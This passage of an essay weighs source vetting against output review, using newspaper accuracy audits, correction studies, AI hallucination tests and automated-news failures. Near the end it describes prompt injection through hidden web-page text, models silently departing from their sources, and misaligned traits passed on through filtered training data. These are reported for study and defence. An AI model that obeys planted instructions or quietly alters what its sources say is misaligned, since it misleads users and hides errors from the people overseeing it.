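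Even this reading is uncertain. Although 46 editors took part, the correlation compares only seven topics, and one of them affects it greatly. Without international news, it would be about .97. Editors' picks differed from the supply by an average of 4.6 percentage points per topic in the equal file and 3.2 in the usual file, which is not a large gap. A few attractive stories could also have produced much of the unevenness. In the equal file, 38 editors chose the most popular card, and three cards that popular would raise a topic's share almost nine points above an even split. A file with an unfamiliar but uneven mix, perhaps one with a lot of labour news, would have been a better test of whether editors follow whatever they receive.

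The two readings matter for oversight because editors who accept any mix would let a supplier change the paper's priorities at will, while editors who follow only a normal-looking feed might notice a sudden change. Neither kind would notice an error that doesn't change the mix of stories, and most factual errors don't. For example, a report that gives the wrong number of deaths in a train crash still counts as one accident story. The experiment did not test whether editors could spot such errors. Although some of the cards carried fictionalised stories, the editors were asked only to choose news.

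### What choosing inputs controls

Selection gives people real power over emphasis. Six of the Wisconsin editors told Gieber that they displayed news about Republicans more prominently, and his audit of their pages confirmed it. A seventh rejected stories about Democrats. Several also rejected gloomy economic news, or gave it little prominence, because their superiors did not want to antagonise local businessmen. Editors also had some power over topics, although they seem to have followed the supplier's mix by default. Choosing which suppliers to trust probably had more effect on accuracy, but a newspaper rarely made that choice, and its wire editor then worked with the suppliers it had chosen.

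Someone who approves sources for an AI agent is worse placed than these editors to catch an error. The editors saw each story before it was printed, but someone who approves a website may see little of what the agent later takes from it. The curator in the earlier calculation has 12 minutes per source, and will catch errors only by using that time to check facts against something outside the source. The wire editors mostly judged whether copy was interesting, clear and short enough, and a false document can be all three.

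The Mindszenty trial also illustrates Bass's point about news gatherers. If Stritch was right about the restrictions there, they had already limited correspondents' reporting before any copy reached Mr. Gates. Comparing the three agencies' stories would probably not have supplied the missing information, since all three had reason to leave out the same things. Mr. Gates could have learned from Stritch's complaint that something was missing, but he rejected it three times.

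## Accuracy audits of published news and of its corrections

The wire-editor studies did not measure how many published stories were wrong, which requires checking with someone who knows the facts. In 1936, Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis dailies, mailed them to people named in the stories and asked what was wrong. He received answers about 591 stories, and 46% of those had at least one error.

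Researchers have used roughly the same method ever since. Jonathan Stray, who writes about measuring accuracy in journalism, reproduces the main results from a 2005 paper by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon:

| Audit | Stories with errors | Errors per story | Stories checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown, 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry, 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
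| Blankenburg, 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall, 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast, 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier, 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer, 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

In the 2005 audit, by far the largest, Maier and Philip Meyer of the University of North Carolina collected 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers. Their assistants clipped every locally written, bylined story from the front page and the local, business and lifestyle sections until they had enough from each paper, leaving out sports, columns and reviews. They then looked for a person in each story who had first-hand knowledge of the events, and sent them the story with a checklist of possible errors. About 68% replied.

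The 61% covers two kinds of error. People found factual errors, such as a wrong name, date or number, in 48% of the stories. They found what researchers call subjective errors in about 47%. These make a story misleading even though it is technically right, for example by leaving out something essential. Many stories had both kinds. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) wrongly described the whole 61% as factual errors.

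It also concluded that American newspapers had become less accurate since Charnley's time. The series of audits is weak evidence of a decline, because the newspapers, questionnaires and response rates changed from one audit to the next, but it is better evidence that the error rate has never been low.

### What goes wrong, and who decides

*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the audit with five regional papers in each country. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories and Italian sources in 52%. The response rate was 50% in Switzerland but only 15% in Italy, so the Italian figure is weak evidence. The kinds of error were much the same as in America.

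| Factual error | US stories | Swiss stories |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Most of these errors did little damage. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), American sources rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, and Swiss sources rated them 2.5. Swiss sources rated errors in their own names the most serious, at 3.6.

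The figures on headline errors help in deciding where to put a check. On most American papers, someone other than the reporter has traditionally written the headline, late in production. If that was the case here, many of these errors arose during editing, the stage meant to remove errors, and an editor who approved the reporter's text beforehand could not have caught them.

All these numbers depend on what the people in the stories reported, and those people are not neutral. Misquotation tops the American list, and a person who regrets a remark has a reason to say the reporter got it wrong. When Tillinghast asked reporters about the alleged errors, they often insisted their work was accurate, and Tillinghast concluded that much of the supposed error was a difference of opinion. Blankenburg found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew, which biases the numbers in the other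 direction.

In a 2009 Irish study, researchers didn't only ask sources about errors. They also fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 of them, or 54%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the high error rates sources report are not just due to their being oversensitive. Kocher and Shaw proposed in 1979 that stories be compared with official records instead, but most of what a newspaper prints has no official record.

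The method can barely detect errors that came from the source, which is a more serious problem, at least for comparing checks on inputs with checks on outputs. Someone who gave the reporter a wrong figure and still believes it will mark the story as correct. Asked why errors had occurred, American sources most often said that the reporter hadn't understood the subject (26%) or was short of time (19%). They blamed misinformation from a source in 0.9% of cases, but because the method misses most such errors, that figure can't be taken as the share of errors that enter with the raw material.

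German research on news agencies found very different results. According to Porlezza and colleagues, Breiden found in 2002 that most factual errors in agency reports based on press releases were already in the releases, and that the agencies generally handled the material accurately. Baerns found in 1999 that about 90% of agency news was correct, but that newspapers multiplied the errors in the rest instead of correcting them. This is what one would expect if other wire editors read copy the way Gieber's did. The American and Swiss audits left out wire copy, so the two sets of studies describe different parts of the paper. Most errors seem to come from suppliers when a newsroom passes material along, but a newsroom that does its own reporting adds many of its own.

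### From a published error to a correction

Maier then searched for corrections to the errors found in ten of the papers. As Slate reported in 2007, about 69% of the 3,600 sources had replied, and they had found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers had corrected 23 of those stories, slightly under 2%. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected*, the researchers mailed nothing until they had finished clipping each paper, so that reporters wouldn't know anyone was watching.

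The earlier invented example assumed that staff find half of all released errors. If they find 2%, even early correction removes only about half a unit of the 37 units of harm left after the other checks, instead of 14.8. This estimate may be too low, since a newspaper might correct its worst errors and ignore minor ones such as misspelled street names. In Maier's data, corrections did seem more likely for front-page stories and for stories with many errors or very bad ones, but 23 corrections are too few to establish this pattern.

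The correction process can fail at several stages, the first being that nobody notices the error. Most readers can't tell that a councillor's age is wrong, and a tenant who gets a confidently worded letter with the wrong notice period has no reason to doubt it. The people in a story are the most likely to spot a mistake, but others can too. In 19 of the 23 corrected stories, the surveyed source had not complained, so presumably someone else had.

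Maier writes in Nieman Reports that only about one in ten sources who found errors told the paper about them. Many thought the error too trivial. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the paper would retaliate.

Complaining made little difference. Of the 130 sources who said they had reported an error, four (3%) got a correction, compared with just under 2% for the other flawed stories. Yet surveys suggest that most American editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows when someone detects an error. Some of the 130 may have told the wrong person, and in some cases the paper may have disagreed that it had made a mistake. Papers also neglect some requests. In 2009 the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman, who handles readers' complaints, discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating from 2004. Porlezza and colleagues compare the reporter's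 position to a prisoner's dilemma, because a reporter who admits every error looks worse than colleagues who don't.

Better systems can increase the number of corrections a newsroom publishes. When National Public Radio adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The *New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and almost nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting complaints by telephone and email. Jack Shafer argued in Slate that this increase showed more rigour rather than more mistakes. He was probably right, so the number of corrections a paper prints is a poor guide to the number of errors it makes.

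Finally, readers of the story may never see the correction. Most of Maier's ten papers printed corrections in a regular spot on page 2 or 3, but the *Grand Forks Herald* put them deep inside, beside the obituaries. Some news sites change or remove a faulty article without saying so, which leaves anyone who has already read it with the wrong information. Maier didn't measure how many people read the corrections, so the share of misinformed readers who see one could be well below the share of stories corrected.

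### What a correction does to someone who reads it

Experiments on readers are more encouraging. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed that included a post from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a man who had supposedly left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. The real CBC had run a story about this man and later retracted it. Participants then saw a second feed with CBC's retraction, an outsider's post questioning the story, both, or neither.

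Among people who saw neither the outsider's post nor CBC's retraction, 63.3% thought it accurate that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner. The outsider's post reduced this to 53.2%, and the retraction reduced it to 19.0%. CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the outsider only asked questions, so the gap doesn't show that readers trust an outlet more than its critics. Surprisingly, seeing both posts reduced belief less than seeing the retraction alone, perhaps because the second message confused people.

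So the retraction removed about 70% of the false belief, and nearly one reader in five still held it. Conditions were close to ideal, since the retraction was one of only five posts in the feed and participants saw it in the same survey as the original story. A newspaper reader might see a correction days later or not at all.

People may also find retractions harder to absorb than other evidence. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) ran a more abstract experiment and found that participants changed their beliefs by about a third less after a retraction than after new evidence carrying the same information. They think this is partly because a retraction is information about information, which is more complicated to process. If that's right, telling the tenant that she must give two months' notice would be better than telling her only that the previous letter was wrong.

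Corrections can also reduce trust in the outlets that issue them. In the CBC experiment, the retraction raised the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.86 points but lowered their trust in the broadcaster by 0.11 points, both on four-point scales. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (Bachmann and Valenzuela, 2023) reports two Chilean experiments, with a total of 1,472 participants, in which political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but also made people trust the news less. The loss of trust in the CBC experiment is small, and most readers would surely accept it in exchange for more accurate beliefs, but an editor deciding whether to answer one of those 130 complaints might not.

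### Errors caught before publication

The audits count only the errors that survive editing, so they can't show how many editors removed. A paper with a 50% error rate might have had excellent editors working on drafts with far more errors. To measure the value of editing, someone has to count the errors that editors catch.

Very few people have done so, partly because few newsrooms have a separate fact-checking stage. In a survey of 259 German newsrooms published in 2006, only six said they had a fact-checking department. The best-known is at the weekly magazine *Der Spiegel*. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World’s Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010), Craig Silverman interviewed two of its staff, who said that about 70 people checked facts there, many of them specialists, including a former doctor who checked medical stories. The checkers generally helped writers with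 research from Monday to Wednesday and checked the finished articles on Thursday and Friday.

Netzwerk Recherche's *Fact-Checking*, the proceedings of the conference where Silverman met the checkers, includes an error count that his article lacks. In 2008 a student writing a thesis counted 1,153 changes that checkers had made to one issue of *Der Spiegel*. Excluding spelling and style, the student found 559 errors and 400 inaccuracies, more than 85% of them rated relevant or very relevant. Editors rejected only about one in eight of the checkers' proposed changes.

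If all 70 checkers spent two full days on that issue, they found about seven errors or inaccuracies per person per day. This gives some idea of the labor required, but the estimate is crude because some checkers worked part-time and the staffing figure is from two years later. A separate team checked about 250 photographs an issue, investigated 20 to 30 of them further, and replaced two or three because of serious errors.

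For example, a magazine's checker spent 20 minutes on a sentence saying that coffee was the world's second-largest commodity market after oil, and then cut it. The writer had cited a newspaper article. The checker found 29 more articles in the magazine's archive making the same claim, none with a source. Coffee ranked behind wheat, soya, wine, maize and chicken in trade statistics for agricultural goods, and 18th in a ranking of exchange-traded commodity contracts.

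Someone who only compared the draft with its source would have passed that sentence, and so might a curator who approved sources by reputation. Under *Der Spiegel*'s rules, checkers should consult sources other than the writer's, and better ones where possible. The two checkers at the business magazine *brand eins* say that confirming the writer read the source correctly isn't verification at all. They reported finding up to ten errors a page in some stories. Checkers who work this way should catch more than the 25% of source errors assumed in the invented example, but they need far more than three minutes an article.

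Independent checking has limits too. Weiß (2010), in *Fact-Checking in deutschen Printredaktionen*, interviewed ten German checkers and found that they treated a statement as correct if it was unlikely to provoke contradiction. This working rule is sensible, but an invention can satisfy it if nobody is in a position to contradict it. In December 2018 *Der Spiegel* admitted that its prize-winning reporter Claas Relotius had made up material in his stories (MediaPost, *'Der Spiegel' Story On Rural America Isn't Fact-Checked, Loaded With Inaccuracies*, 2018). Part of the reason the magazine's checkers had not stopped him may be that, under its 2010 rules, they needed the editors' agreement before they could question informants who were the subject of a story.

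*The New Yorker*'s checkers telephone the people in a story. They began going over the content of quotations with those people after a libel suit over two 1983 articles. The checker on those articles had talked to the subject at length but apparently never raised the disputed quotes. Misquotation is the most common factual error in the American audits, so these calls probably catch many errors that a checker who didn't call would miss. Peter Canby, who ran the checking department, said that one or two small mistakes still got into a typical issue.

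His figure covers only the mistakes that came to light, and Maier's work suggests that could be a small fraction. It also can't be compared with *Der Spiegel*'s 959 catches, which come from another magazine in another country. Calculating a detection rate requires the number of errors caught and the number left in the same issue, and the thesis gives only the number caught. It shows that checkers can remove many errors from professional writers' work, but 959 could be nearly all the errors in that issue or half of them.

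### Newspapers that cut their copy desks

Another way to measure what editing removes is to see what happens without it. Many American papers have shrunk or abolished their copy desks, whose editors read each story for errors before publication. The *New York Times* eliminated its desk in 2017 and the *Texas Tribune* in August 2023. In the Center for Journalism Ethics article *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, Merrill Perlman, who once ran the *Times*'s copy desks, says that everyone who now handles a story has a stake in it, whereas the copy editor did not.

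The *Washington Post* cut its full-time copy editors from about 75 in early 2005 to 43 in mid-2008. Its ombudsman reported a jump in errors after the cuts, and so did the *Orlando Sentinel*'s public editor in 2007, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Both were well placed to know, but readers who have heard about layoffs may look harder for mistakes, and both papers were making other cuts at around the same time.

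In a more systematic comparison, described by Poynter (2016), Justin Martin and Ralph Martins looked at five daily papers for a year before and a year after each moved its copy editing elsewhere. After the move, one paper printed more corrections, one printed fewer, and three printed about the same number. It is hard to conclude from this even that the result depends on the arrangement, as the American Press Institute inferred. The papers still had copy editors, who worked in another building and in only one case for an outside company. The researchers also counted corrections rather than errors. If papers correct about 2% of their flawed stories, errors could rise a lot without a noticeable rise in corrections, especially if the people who used to handle complaints had also left.

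Fred Vultee, a former newspaper editor, took eight badly edited articles that news organisations had published, edited them properly, and compared how readers judged the two versions. The American Press Institute reports that readers could tell the difference and that it affected their willingness to pay. That may persuade a publisher to keep a copy desk, but Vultee was fixing grammar, word choice and organisation. His readers would not have noticed a wrong number in a well-written sentence.

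There is little evidence on which errors copy desks remove. A good test would be to send Charnley's questionnaire to the people named in two sets of stories from the same paper, one copy-edited and the other not. American newspapers had both kinds of story around 2009, when John Russial surveyed 155 of them and found that only half always copy-edited the stories they put online.

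## Tests of AI systems that write from approved sources

Input-only curation works only if the AI system writes accurately from good material. Researchers can test this by giving a system documents they trust and counting the answers that the documents don't support.

In the best-known early test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools draw on the companies' own edited collections of cases and legal guidance. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers were wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support them. GPT-4, answering from memory, had the same problems in 43% of its answers.

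Good sources seem to prevent some drafting errors. At face value, the collections prevented between a quarter and three-fifths of GPT-4's errors. That range includes the figure from the invented example, where vetting the sources had to prevent about 42% of drafting errors to match an editor who read every article. But GPT-4 had no documents, whereas software in a newsroom without a curator would still have some, so vetting alone probably prevents less. The tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, and one of the tools with the lowest error rate gave incomplete answers, or none, to most of the questions.

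### Documents with known contents

Stanford's method needs an expert to judge each answer. Roig (2026) avoided this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* by filling a database with made-up entities and using templates to turn it into documents. Roig then questioned 35 openly downloadable AI models about the documents. The database held the right answer to every question, and the documents contained no errors for the models to repeat.

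Some questions were about an entity or detail that appeared nowhere in the documents, so the model should have said it couldn't find an answer. With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions, and other strong models did so for 5–7%. The rate of invention nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it exceeded 10% for every model tested. Only 11 of the 35 models took the 200,000-token test, and GLM 4.5, one of the most accurate on the shortest test, was not among them, so part of the final rise may be due to the change in which models were tested.

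A tool whose users mostly ask about things the documents cover would invent answers less often than in these tests. Finding facts and admitting that the documents lack an answer were separate abilities. Qwen3 235B answered about 89% of all questions correctly but still invented an answer to nearly 23% of the unanswerable ones. A housing association that tested its agent only on questions its policy file covers could easily miss these invented answers.

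Because of the effect of length, a curator who approves ten relevant files instead of several hundred loosely related ones should reduce invented claims as well as keep out bad sources. But a smaller collection leaves more questions unanswerable, and a system is more likely to invent answers to those questions.

### Summaries of supplied documents

Summarising is a simpler task, since the system is given the whole text. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, gave models more than 7,700 articles and told them to summarise each using only the information in it. The articles ranged from news stories to technical manuals. Vectara then used its own detection model to check whether each summary was consistent with its article.

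When this test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest failure rate, at 3.3%. Several models that were then among the most capable, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed on more than 10% of articles, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6%. Models failed more often on longer and more technical articles.

In the invented example, the input check removed more errors than review only if fewer than about 18 of the 1,000 articles had drafting errors. Vectara's best result amounts to 33 unfaithful summaries per 1,000. That favours review, but less clearly because a summary can fail the test by adding something true that wasn't in the article, which breaks the rules without misleading anyone. The models tested are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

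The automated judge also makes the results less certain. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers acknowledged limitations in current detection methods and introduced a second judge that learns from examples of hallucinations labelled by people. A missed hallucination lowers a model's measured failure rate and a false alarm raises it, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

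Giving an AI system more source material does not necessarily prevent unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three AI models summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Williams then gave the system access to a structured database of medical research, which raised its faithfulness score by only 0.013, a statistically significant improvement that a reader would be unlikely to notice.

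### A reporter's 300 documents

Reporters often need a tool to draw on many documents at once. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 documents, mostly news articles and court papers, about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments to detailed ones about particular cases, and varied how many documents each tool received.

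Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Because one person judged a small number of answers on one topic, these percentages are rough, as Hagar and colleagues acknowledge, and they are less informative than the kinds of error.

Most of the hallucinations contained no invented names or numbers, though several included fabricated quotations. More often, a tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers. Tools also described documents in ways the text didn't support, such as by claiming that an article was for a general audience. An editor looking for wrong dates and misspelled names would miss errors like these.

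None of these tests reuses Stanford's legal questions, so they can't measure how much AI systems have improved since 2024. The best systems now seldom invent facts when given a short, relevant set of documents. Errors of emphasis and attribution seem to have been harder to eliminate, at least in tools from mid-2025.

### Assistants that search the open web

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters), gave AI assistants much more freedom to choose their sources. It is one of the largest international audits of AI answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions in its own language and told the assistants to use its material where possible, and some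 added questions of their own. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, and the main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of those answers. Sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a claim that the cited page didn't support, were the most common and affected 31%. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini raised the overall rate substantially, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three.

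An accurate answer could count towards the 45% if it cited nothing, so the figure is not the rate at which AI gets the news wrong. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their reporting, which may have made them strict.

A bigger limitation for choosing between checking inputs and checking outputs is that the assistants searched the open web, so the figure combines errors caused by bad sources with errors caused by bad writing. Copilot's answer to the BBC, based on a BBC article from 2006, was that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. A curator who removed old articles would have prevented that error. Gemini's answer was that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Choosing different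 sources would not have prevented this error, because the source was already the right one.

An earlier BBC study allows a rough comparison over six months. In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

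In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested six commercial chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong, and the researchers used three AI models to sort the errors by cause.

| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
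|---|---|
| Found no sufficiently relevant source | 38.8% |
| Answered from a related source with different facts | 32.7% |
| Six other causes together | 28.5% |

When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always got the answer right. Errors from the other six causes made up only about 3% of all answers. This is the best evidence for input-only curation, since it suggests that a current system rarely misreads the right document when given it.

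The test was easy in some respects, though. A multiple-choice question asks for one detail and lists the correct answer among the options, so it doesn't test whether a chatbot would drop a qualification or alter a quotation. When Suzgun and Zou had chatbots answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the full account of the audit, also calls the BBC a best case for retrieval, because search engines index it well.

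After a curator has approved the sources, the software still has to choose which one to use. One chatbot, asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, relied on an English-language industry site and answered 10%, while the BBC's Hindi story gave 7%. The same could happen inside an approved collection. If a housing association approves 300 files, its agent can still open the policy for the wrong type of tenancy.

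Curators approve the sources but don't normally vet users' questions. A tenant who writes "since I only have to give a month's notice" is giving the system a premise that nobody has approved. Suzgun and Zou tested the effect of false premises by altering some of the questions so that each contained a small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution. Four leading chatbots were 88% to 96% accurate on normal questions, but their accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 70% for Grok 4 down to 19% for GPT-5.

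Future audits could separate these causes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual accuracy tests for AI models, already gives separate scores for searching and for answering from supplied documents.

### Errors that arise after the input

A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their audit sorts errors by what is wrong with the answer. Sorting them by the information a reviewer would need to spot them helps in deciding where to put a check.

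Suppose a newspaper's software has two approved council reports, both accurate. The March report warns that the Mill Lane bridge may need repairs costing up to £2 million, and includes a surveyor's opinion that the work isn't urgent. The June report says the Station Road bridge has closed to lorries. In November the software writes an article about Mill Lane.

| Error | Invented example | Could someone reading only the output spot it? |
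|---|---|---|
| Invention | The council has hired a contractor. | Rarely. The reader would have to search both reports to establish that neither mentions one. |
| Paraphrase turned into quotation | "There's no rush," the surveyor said. | No. The reader needs the original wording. |
| Two sources merged | The Mill Lane bridge has closed to lorries. | Only with local knowledge. Otherwise the reader needs both reports. |
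| Qualification dropped | The bridge needs £2 million of repairs. | No. The sentence looks complete without "may" and "up to". |
| Old material presented as current | The council issued the warning this week. | Sometimes, if the output shows the source's date. Otherwise the reader needs the source, and perhaps a newer one. |
| Headline stronger than the text | "Mill Lane bridge unsafe" | Yes, by comparing the headline with the article. |
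| Wrong action at the publishing step | The article appears with a photograph of the Station Road bridge. | Not from the draft. Someone has to look at the published page and know the bridges. |

Someone who reads only the output can reliably spot only the headline error. The editor in the invented example caught 60% of drafting errors while spending three minutes on each article. An editor without the sources would probably catch far fewer, and one who checked every sentence against them would need more than three minutes.

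The EBU and BBC audit contains real cases of several of these errors. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. Perplexity, for example, quoted a union leader's complaint about "drastic pay reductions" when the BBC article it cited had "savage pay cuts". The meaning hardly changed, but a reader could discover the misquotation only by opening the article. In another answer, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal, although the source named the minister correctly.

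When a story develops quickly, assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account, according to journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle. All four assistants struggled to say how many people had died in the earthquake in Myanmar. Articles published on different days could each have given a death toll that was correct at the time. Approving all of those articles would have been reasonable but would not have prevented the mistake.

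Out-of-date answers are occasionally easy to catch. A month after Pope Francis died, Copilot's answer named him as the current pope but also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT's answer also named Francis but left out his death, so a reader would have needed to know about it already to catch the error.

Citations can make review quicker by taking the editor to the relevant passage, and Hagar and colleagues recommend tools that require them. Editors still have reason to open the links rather than just count them, given the 31% of answers with serious sourcing problems. One answer to Radio France cited a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in the answer.

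### Approved sources that mislead the software

Even a careful curator will sometimes approve a source that contains a false statement. If the software repeats that statement, as happened with the outdated policy file, only a reviewer who checks another source can catch the error.

An AI system might also depart from the source without telling anyone. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests of how 19 models summarised documents containing particular claims. It attributes such departures to alignment training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to behave. Silently omitting a false claim may keep one reader from being misled, but it prevents the curator from learning that the source is bad. If the claim was true, omitting it introduces a new error.

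A document may also contain an instruction meant for the AI system that reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, someone could put white text on a white web page telling any AI system to recommend a certain company. People looking at the page wouldn't notice the text, but a language model receives it in the same stream as its user's instructions and may follow it.

Approving the website offers limited protection, because someone can add the instruction the next day or post it in a comment section the curator never considered. Saving a copy of the approved page would keep out later changes, but the agent would also miss genuine updates. The instruction's effect depends on the agent's tools. If the agent only drafts letters, a reviewer may wonder why a letter about notice periods recommends a removal firm. If it can also send files, it may send a tenant's records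 before the reviewer has a draft to read.

### Curated training data

AI developers face the same choice at an earlier stage. They can control what a model learns by filtering its training text, or they can test and restrict the model afterward.

Filtering training data can work very well when the aim is to keep out a body of knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models knew less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text to restore the knowledge, and the filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training.

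But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The filter controlled what the models learned in training and had no effect on what they might read later, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences.

Filtering is less reliable when the aim is to control how a model behaves. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

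The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers. This time the filter also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. A person could have read every line of the filtered data and found nothing objectionable.

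The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern only a closely related model can pick up. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) later traced most of the effect to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. It also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

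A developer can therefore reduce the risk by checking which model wrote the numbers, which is more useful here than reading them. If the records of their source are missing or wrong, the developer can discover the trait only by testing the finished model.

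## Failures in newsrooms that published automated text without review

Several publishers have tried something close to input-only curation. They chose a data feed, an archive or a supplier, then published the resulting text without anyone reading it first. Their failures give some idea of where such errors come from and whether a human reviewer could have caught them before publication.

### Stories written from data feeds

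The *Los Angeles Times* has a program called Quakebot that writes short earthquake reports by copying the figures from each US Geological Survey (USGS) email alert into a template. The newspaper's journalists approved the template, a minimum magnitude, and the USGS alerts as the only source.

On June 21, 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of a 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake when they accidentally triggered a USGS alert for a new magnitude 6.8 earthquake. The *Los Angeles Times* automatically published a story a minute later, at 4:52 p.m., and tweeted it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017). Reporters soon wondered why nobody had felt anything, and the USGS announced that the alert was false. The *Times*'s log, which the press-ethics site iMediaEthics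 reproduces, shows that the paper marked the story as wrong at 4:55, but the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) reports that the retraction took 20 minutes.

The alert's subject line gave the date as June 29, 2025, eight years in the future. According to *California earthquake alarm sounded*, that is why few other news organisations reacted to it. The earthquake also never appeared on the USGS website. A reviewer who read the alert could have noticed the date and checked the website. A rule rejecting any earthquake with a future date would have worked just as well, without taking anyone's time.

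Someone may have reviewed the story. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2014) reported that Quakebot prepared a post and its creator, Ken Schwencke, only had to press "publish". An earthquake woke him at 6:27 one morning, and his story was up by 6:30. In 2017 a *Times* spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor still reviewed every Quakebot post. That is hard to reconcile with the 2017 story, which appeared a minute after the alert. If an editor did approve it, the review was too hasty to be of much use.

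The USGS responded by adding a step to its own process that required a person to confirm such alerts, but this did not end false reports. One Monday in March 2026, its automated system registered several earthquakes in Northern California that had not happened, and the *Sacramento Bee*'s "CA Earthquake Bot" published stories about them. The USGS quickly withdrew its reports, but SFist (2026) found the *Bee*'s stories still online later that week, linking to USGS pages that no longer existed. The bot had not acted on the retractions. Programmers could make such a bot withdraw a story whenever its source does, which would correct errors after publication with very little effort.

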